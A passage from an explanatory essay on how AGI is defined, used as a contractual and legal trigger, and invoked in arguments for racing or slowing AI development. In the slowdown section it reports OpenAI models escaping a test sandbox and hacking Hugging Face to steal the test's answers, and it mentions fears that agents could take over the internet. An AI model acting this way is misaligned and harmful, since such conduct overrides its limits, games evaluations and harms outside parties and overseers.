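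Definitions of AGI can also be made easier to meet. Mitchell predicted in January 2025 that people would try to "redefine it into existence" by choosing a definition that existing systems already met. Many definitions had already become less demanding by leaving out physical work. In any case, the AI effect is an argument against people who deny that machines have reached AGI, so it does not apply to Toner, who accepts that they have reached it by some definitions.

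### Scoring the definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a framework for judging definitions of AGI without declaring any of them true. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent judges could agree on whether a system meets the definition.
- **Breadth:** the definition requires ability in many areas and fixes them before anyone sees the results, or requires success in unfamiliar conditions.
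- **Autonomy:** the definition states whether a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison:** the definition specifies which people or what other standard a system must match.
- **Stability:** the same rule gives comparable results over time.

There is no total score, because adding up the ratings would hide the differences between definitions. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can revise it.

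| What counts as AGI | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people on a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reaching a level on a scale (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a well-educated adult's mental abilities (AGI score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
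| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones also considers the view that no single definition is available or desirable. This view rates low on testability, and the other criteria do not apply to it.

No definition in the table is rated high on every criterion, and those that most easily support an announcement of AGI are weak on comparison and stability. To show why this matters, Aguilera Briones examines the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first definition could confirm this claim, and only for someone who accepts the choice of tasks. The economic definition can't be used to assess it without evidence about jobs, and the other three did not confirm it for the systems of 2024 and 2025. The claim doesn't require a system to match the adult's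 less impressive-looking abilities, such as remembering last week, even though mentioning an educated adult makes it sound strong.

Those verdicts are already dated, because they relied partly on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra has since come close to a perfect score on the harder ARC-AGI-3. The ratings are also open to challenge because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them alone and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other judges would agree. The high rating for the AGI score's testability seems generous, since people grade some of its tasks by hand.

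The ratings also serve only one purpose, reaching a fair public verdict on whether a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to trigger protective action early should tolerate some false alarms, while a forecaster might prefer one that follows a measurable trend. A risk analyst could therefore reasonably prefer a definition with lower ratings.

### Replacement terms

Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI. Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* says he prefers "powerful AI" because he considers AGI overhyped, and it calls both notions "squishy". Toner recommends choosing a term to suit the argument. Someone who predicts a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it, and someone who only means that AI has far to go can say so. The six main candidates differ in how informative they would be to a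 risk analyst.

| Term | Usual meaning | What it would tell a risk analyst | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | How large the changes would be, but not which abilities would cause them | How much change is enough, and who can tell before it happens |
| Powerful AI | AI that surpasses top experts in most fields and works alone for long periods | That many users could get expert help, including with weapons | Which fields count, and how much independence is needed |
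| General-purpose AI | AI that people can use for many kinds of task | That one model could be misused in many ways, but not how capable it is | How many kinds of task are enough |
| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than people in most or all respects | That people might be unable to check or resist it | How far is "far", and what to say about a system that excels in only some fields |
| Fully automated AI research | AI that does all the work of developing better AI | That progress could accelerate and leave less time for safety work | Whether people may still set goals or approve experiments |
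| Self-sufficient AI | AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | That AI could survive without human cooperation | How long it must last without help, and on what scale |

"Transformative AI" avoids the dispute about intelligence because it refers only to effects, but analysts may recognise those effects too late to prevent harm. "Powerful AI" has almost the same ambiguities as AGI, including which experts a system must beat and at what. "General-purpose AI" is the least disputed of the six as a label for current models, but it cannot mark a future change because it covers both the first ChatGPT and Astra.

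Toner considers superintelligence a vague concept too, but one still distant enough to be useful as a direction. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* agrees with much of her argument but doubts that superintelligence is so far away in some domains. If it is closer, the term could cause the same confusion as AGI when machines surpass people in one field after another. The White House's decision to use "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general makes this confusion more likely.

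Goldfeder and colleagues propose another replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". This is AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it learns. But they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so disputes about values would continue. The requirement to exceed people also raises the familiar question of which people the AI must exceed.

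Fully automated AI research and self-sufficient AI are the most informative of the six because each describes a condition directly linked to a risk. "Fully automated" still has borderline cases, such as research at a company whose staff only approve the budget. But an analyst could ask the company what its staff still do and how much slower the research would be without AI, and neither answer depends on a theory of intelligence.

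Each of these more precise terms covers only part of the problem. AI cannot be self-sufficient until machines can run mines, power stations and chip factories, but a model could help someone engineer a pandemic long before then. Replacing "AGI" with "self-sufficient AI" would therefore make the concept clearer but give analysts a much later warning.

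## How AGI works as a trigger in charters, contracts and laws

A vague term can cause more trouble in a contract or a statute than in conversation, because someone must decide whether an event has happened. OpenAI has twice used AGI as a trigger, meaning an event that starts or ends a duty or a right. Its 2018 charter promised help to a rival that came close to AGI, and its agreement with Microsoft would have ended some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. Legislators have mostly preferred triggers they can measure, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

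### The charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

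Two developers in a close race both have a reason to skip safety tests that take months. If one drops out and lends its staff to the other, the remaining developer has time to run the tests. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the company's promise to assist a rival instead of racing it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

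The suggested trigger is a forecast, so it could take effect before anyone had built AGI, while help would still be useful. But analysts can't forecast success without defining it. Suppose they give a rival a 60% chance of building, within two years, a system that outperforms typical office workers, and a 10% chance of building one that outperforms leading experts. The charter's phrase "outperform humans" could mean either, and OpenAI would owe its help only under the first reading. OpenAI would also need to know how far a rival's secret research had progressed.

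"Success" could also mean either building AGI first or building it at all. If it means building AGI first, three evenly matched companies would each have about a one in three chance, so none would reach the trigger, even though this is the kind of race that worried OpenAI. If it means building AGI at all, all three might reach the trigger in the same month, and OpenAI would have to choose which rival to help.

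The charter does not specify who would settle these questions or judge whether a rival is "value-aligned". In practice OpenAI would decide, and if it answered yes, it would have to give up its own attempt to build AGI.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, does not include the promise, an omission noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). Altman instead expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments, international bodies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise in one respect, since such a period could begin without any rival pulling ahead. But Altman does not commit OpenAI to such periods, and he gives no condition that would let an outsider tell when one had begun. He does not withdraw the old promise, although he says that OpenAI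 will be transparent about how and why its principles change.

The new principles do suggest a possible reason for dropping it. Altman wants people to hold power over AI "in a decentralized way", whereas uniting the leading developers behind one project would concentrate that power. Desmarais quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have the ring.

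### The history of the Microsoft clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been achieved, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The columnist Matt Levine imagined the board building a benign superintelligence, paying investors their capped returns and then parting ways with them.

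The charter's definition was a weak basis for a decision worth so much money. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a financial test for AGI. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The $100 billion profit test made sense as a commercial term, because it protected the investors from losing their rights before OpenAI had the means to pay them. But it is a poor test of general ability. A narrow product with a large enough market could pass it, and a very general system could fail if competitors with equally good systems drove prices down. The test was also less precise than it looks. A system may be "able" to generate $100 billion long before it has done so, and the reported wording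 sets no period over which to count the profits. OpenAI and Microsoft could still have disagreed about whether a system had passed, because they would have had to forecast its profits.

In October 2025 the companies signed new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI and reduced the effects of a declaration (OpenAI, 2025). An amendment on 27 April 2026 reduced those effects further (OpenAI, 2026).

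| Microsoft's right or income | Effect of verified AGI under the October 2025 terms | Position announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Would stop being exclusive, but would still run to 2032 and include models built after AGI | Runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Would end, or would end in 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned |
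| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Would end, with payments spread over a longer period | Continues through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a cap |
| Exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Would end | Has ended without AGI |

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature claim, but it could only respond to a declaration by OpenAI, which could delay one indefinitely. The October announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. It also included another kind of trigger, based on computation. Microsoft was now free to pursue AGI itself, but any models it built for that purpose with OpenAI's technology before a declaration would be subject to limits on computation. The companies set those limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

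Willison notes that a joint statement on 27 February 2026 said "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". The October announcement had not included the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion test was still part of it.

Two months later, the April amendment made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase only an "apparent reference" to the clause. The announcement does not mention AGI or the expert panel, so it is unclear from the announcement alone whether a verified declaration could still have ended Microsoft's research rights before 2030. Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which suggests that it could not.

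### The incentives to declare or deny AGI

While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration. It paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica. If its revenue were $50 billion a year, ending the payments one year sooner would save $10 billion. A declaration would also have freed OpenAI to sell through other cloud companies. The power to declare AGI was valuable in negotiations even if unused, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, so it had a strong reason to deny that any system was AGI, however capable.

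The two companies' interests partly overlapped. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data centres, and a lawsuit over a disputed declaration of AGI could have cost OpenAI more than the declaration saved. From October 2025 Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so its net loss on every dollar OpenAI stopped paying it would be about 73 cents. That still gave Microsoft a reason to deny that AGI had been reached, though a slightly weaker one.

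After the April 2026 amendment, the payments no longer depended on whether OpenAI declared AGI. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" five months later, the claim could attract customers and investors without costing Microsoft any revenue or requiring a panel's approval. OpenAI had less to gain from a false declaration than before, but also less reason to expect a formal challenge.

### AGI in American defence law

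The US Congress has put AGI into a statute without making anything depend on its arrival. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. Its tasks include writing a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI.

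The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. An earlier bill for the same committee, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". That definition would have left it largely unclear when a system became AGI, since a system might have the "potential" to match people years before it did so.

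The gap matters less here than it did in OpenAI's contract because the committee works to a fixed schedule. It must meet at least every three months, report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and close at the end of that year, whether or not anyone builds AGI. The members can study several definitions at once, and a poor choice would mainly make their report less useful. The requirement that the policy cover systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI, could still cause trouble. If Brockman is right about Astra, some AGI already exists, and the committee would have to decide whether a policy for future systems should cover it.

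The committee may also struggle for practical reasons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. By 30 June 2026 they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, although the law does not require the Pentagon to announce this. But they think a deadline from Congress could make senior officials plan for AGI when they would otherwise neglect it.

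A proposal for the following year's defence act tried to tie the term to particular dangers. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Representative Harrigan of North Carolina defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including biological and nuclear applications, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. This definition is more informative for a defence department than a comparison with general human intelligence, but it still requires breadth, so a system that was superhuman only at hacking would not count. Harrigan also wanted the Pentagon to maintain definitions of several tiers of AGI, based on the abilities that matter most for national security. Officials could then respond differently to each tier.

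The White House's "Super Intelligence" order adds another term for lawyers to interpret. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If the term remains a name for AI in general, a law that imposed strict duties on "super intelligence" would need a further test to separate the most capable models from simpler software such as spam filters.

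### Laws that use other triggers

The main laws on advanced AI do not use the concept of AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10^26 operations together with a threshold for the developer's revenue.

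| Law | Trigger for the main duties | Examples of those duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
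| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

Developers can estimate training computation before they start. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of model weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, even if they define intelligence differently.

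SB 53 also requires safety frameworks to address catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The definition does not require the model to be generally intelligent.

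### What computation and revenue miss

Training computation measures effort, and its relation to ability changes as methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year for the same result, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but it would fall far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. A small model trained on biological data could also be dangerous without coming near either threshold.

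The figure also leaves out much of what happens after training. The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9% in another. A developer can improve a system by giving it better memory, more tools or more computing time for each task, none of which necessarily adds to the training total. A company might also use 10^26 operations to train a weak model that poses little danger.

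Revenue is an even more indirect measure, because it doesn't show whether a particular model can help make a pathogen. A threshold of $500 million is easy to check from accounts and spares small companies paperwork they may not be able to afford. But a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before selling anything. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring every developer above the computation threshold to report critical incidents, though only those that also exceed the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework.

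### What a workable trigger needs

The Microsoft clause shows why a measurable trigger is not enough, since its $100 billion test measured neither general ability nor danger. A trigger for safety duties should depend on the ability that makes the duty necessary. If the concern is hacking, the trigger should depend on what a model can do to a realistic computer network, and the duty might be to restrict access to the model. AGI covers so many abilities that no single safeguard would suit all of them.

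The trigger must also come early enough. A test based on profits can be met only after a company has a very valuable system, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. Computation is useful here despite its faults, because it can trigger testing before a developer releases a model. The test results can then determine which safeguards the model needs. Some companies' own capability thresholds work this way, though the companies themselves usually judge whether a model has crossed them.

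Someone without a stake in the answer should be able to start the process of deciding whether a trigger has been met. OpenAI's expert panel had to wait for OpenAI to declare AGI. Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can alert regulators to a model, and the Commission can designate it as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the computation threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk, and can later ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature acts.

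These powers make a bad threshold less harmful, but they also make the rules somewhat less predictable for developers. Regulators can use them only if they know a model exists. They might have no reason to investigate a company that trained a dangerous model efficiently, stayed below the computation threshold and used the model only internally.

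## How AGI is used to argue for urgency

People who want quick action on AI often treat AGI as a deadline. They disagree about what to do, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. AGI is near.
2. Its arrival will change the stakes abruptly or irreversibly.
3. Preparing for it will take longer than the time left.
4. People must therefore act now.

The argument that AGI is near and would change a great deal supports urgency only if "AGI" means the same thing in both claims. Someone might predict that AGI is near, meaning a system that passes most exams, and then describe the consequences of a system that could run an army without people. This does not show that anything drastic is near, because the first system may change little and the second may be much further off.

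The third premise is that AI advances faster than political institutions act. Anthropic's Dario Amodei likened these institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now wrote most of the leading developers' software. If a treaty with inspections takes eight years to negotiate, governments that expect AGI in thirty years can put off the talks for two decades, but those that expect it in five cannot finish in time even if they start now.

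### Racing and deterrence

The argument for urgency does not settle what action to take. If the main danger is that a rival gets AGI first, the best preparation is to get it sooner. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this approach in November 2024. MeriTalk reported that its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the American project that built the first atomic bombs. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* had also described a contest with China.

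The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different standards, and a programme that aimed to equal people might finish years before one that aimed to beat the best expert at every task. Only the second would clearly produce the overwhelming advantage that would justify a national effort on this scale.

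*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) agrees with the commission that the situation is urgent but rejects its advice. It argues that if a rival state builds a vastly more powerful AI, its competitors' survival is at risk even if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone's survival is at risk if it loses control. Other governments therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

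On this view, an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. In one of the paper's scenarios, the United States outpaces China, escapes sabotage and keeps control of a self-improving AI. But the United States never gets superintelligence or a decisive weapon, so it has alarmed a nuclear-armed rival without gaining the power to protect itself.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because each side slows the other down, but doubts that it could stop progress permanently. Deterrence could also lead to military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff much less stable. Deterrence also requires both sides to recognise which projects are threatening, and "AGI" is a poor criterion for this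 because two governments could watch the same project and disagree about whether it qualified.

### Calls to slow down

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The letter used an existing model as its limit, so developers could have applied it at once, at least roughly. The limit in the 2025 statement was closer to the feared outcome, but nobody can be sure in advance which training run would produce superintelligence.

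The next major appeal came in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In the passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they say that society may need to "buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The passage concerns "automated AI development", so the request does not depend on a definition of AGI.

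The statement followed a serious security failure in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Sam Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

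In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then asked for an actual slowdown. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

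His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block internal training as well as public releases. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves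 itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

One possible speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model is allowed to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. He said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. He still rejects a complete halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

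### What the forecasts predict

People often cite surveys of AI researchers as evidence that AGI is near, or that it is not. One series of surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when they would be able to do so for every occupation. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares their combined forecasts with those from two earlier surveys.

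| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In the 2023 forecasts, the date by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. This gap is hard to explain, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does, including the parts that link one task to the next, they could do the surgeon's work. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption should not explain the gap.

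The wording probably explains much of the gap. "Task" suggests something short and self-contained, such as reading a scan, whereas "occupation" suggests years of responsibility for patients, colleagues and unexpected problems. The occupation question also followed questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded respondents of specific obstacles. Few respondents had reason to notice a conflict, because different people answered the two questions. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that survey, called the two questions "logically similar" but found much later dates for full automation.

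Forecasts even depend on how the question is phrased, which has nothing to do with AI itself. Some respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The second group's answers implied later dates. For example, a person might say an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2045, but give it only a 20% chance when asked how likely it is by 2043.

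The 2023 forecasts are also old by the field's standards. The even-odds date for machines doing every task had moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and the respondents had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026. More recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but for other milestones. Khoja gave even odds of a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028. In November 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Brockman thinks AGI is already here. Because these milestones differ, all three could be right even if machines need many more decades to master every occupation.

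The argument for urgency can still hold even if the even-odds date is distant. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. The survey respondents who gave even odds by 2047 also gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. If the result could be an irreversible catastrophe, a 10% chance might justify expensive preparations. But this reply depends mostly on the second premise, because a small chance of AGI is alarming only if its arrival would be disastrous.

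### Whether AGI would change things abruptly

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that premise in their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which they consider a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project. The explosion clearly showed that the bomb worked, and the weapon affected the war at once. They argue that AGI has neither property, so a company's announcement that it had reached AGI should not change what businesses or governments do.

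Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that inventions take time to spread. Before a hospital can benefit from a new model, someone must build a product for it, train the staff, reorganise their work and settle who is liable for mistakes. This process took decades for electricity and computers. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it mattered because it lasted so long. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, with workers moving to tasks that machines have not yet taken over.

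Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that there is a level of capability beyond which people inevitably lose control of AI. They base this on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model may be able to design a medical experiment, but it cannot perform one on patients unless people let it. They think businesses will have strong reasons to supervise AI, and that regulators can add to them.

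Narayanan and Kapoor had set out their general view a month earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

The Hugging Face attack complicates the distinction between capability and power. OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and to another company's servers by hacking, so their capability became power without any decision by their developers. The incident also gives some support to those who defend the distinction, because outside defences worked after the restrictions on the agents had failed. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

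The argument that adoption will be slow applies better to AI's benefits than to attacks that use it. A bank may need years to reorganise around a new model, but a criminal who wants to rob the bank needs only one working copy and has no staff to retrain. Dangerous uses can therefore appear well before the economic effects, so the economy's slow adjustment does not guarantee safety. The relevant milestone is still when a model acquires a particular skill, rather than when it reaches AGI.

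In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI could speed up its own development without limit, because research also depends on scarce computing power, real-world data and unfashionable ideas. But they conceded that they might be wrong, that self-improvement could then have some sudden effects, and that people should build early warning systems for it. They added that definitions of AGI do not capture self-improvement of this kind, which could come long before or after AGI.

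By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were giving more weight to self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change, but they want researchers to study each obstacle and perhaps remove it. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will delay the benefits, so the next question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. To deal with the risks, they want society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on making AI models behave well.

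They also plan to measure progress towards self-improvement. Most existing evaluations use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has improved rapidly at these. Kapoor and colleagues believe it is much weaker at open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

### Evidence from automated AI research

People who expect sudden change reply that AI is already speeding up the work that matters most, which is AI development itself. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. The team examined employee surveys and internal data on staffing, training computation and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models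 about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

At twice the old pace, a year's progress takes six months. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, so a year's progress might take roughly four to eleven months. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders will find the conclusions hard to check.

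In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a much more alarming conclusion from METR's findings. He thinks progress is several months ahead of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, and he sees no clear bottleneck. Using what he calls a naive extrapolation, he estimates that full self-improvement is less than a year away, but he accepts that METR's figures could be wrong or that an unexpected bottleneck could appear.

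A doubling of speed does not by itself show that an explosion has begun. If research stays twice as fast, each further year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months, but if every such advance doubles the speed again, the next ones take six months, then three, then six weeks. METR's estimate of the current pace is consistent with both paths. They differ in whether research keeps accelerating, and METR found no obvious obstacle to that over the next year.

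The dispute with Kapoor and colleagues depends largely on what AI research consists of. AI can try thousands of versions of a program for training models and keep the fastest, because each version can be tested quickly. This method doesn't suit deciding which unproven idea deserves a month of a company's computing power, because nobody can check the answer quickly. If most progress comes from work that can be tested quickly, people may soon matter little. If slower judgements are essential, researchers will continue to limit the pace of progress however fast the machines write code. METR's doubling and the rejected research papers are compatible with either possibility.

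Better measurement would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. That is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for a clear warning, and it weakens the hope of a compromise between the two camps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already explained why they found it hard to see a middle ground between their view and that of AI 2027.

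### The case against a race

A race to AGI makes sense only if the winner gains a lasting advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and their knowledge spreads quickly. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. Drawing on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. They saw America's real advantage as its greater use of cloud computing and better training of workers.

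Supporters of a race can answer that a lead of a few months would be enough if the leader's AI then improved itself rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that answer, but they are themselves uncertain about self-improvement, so it is hard to dismiss completely. The value of coming first, like the significance of the evidence from Anthropic, therefore depends on the unresolved question of whether AI will rapidly improve itself.

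Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that American writers have too little evidence for their claim that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and that the claim could help bring about the race it describes. If American officials announce a Manhattan Project for AGI because they believe China has one, Chinese officials will have a good reason to start their own.

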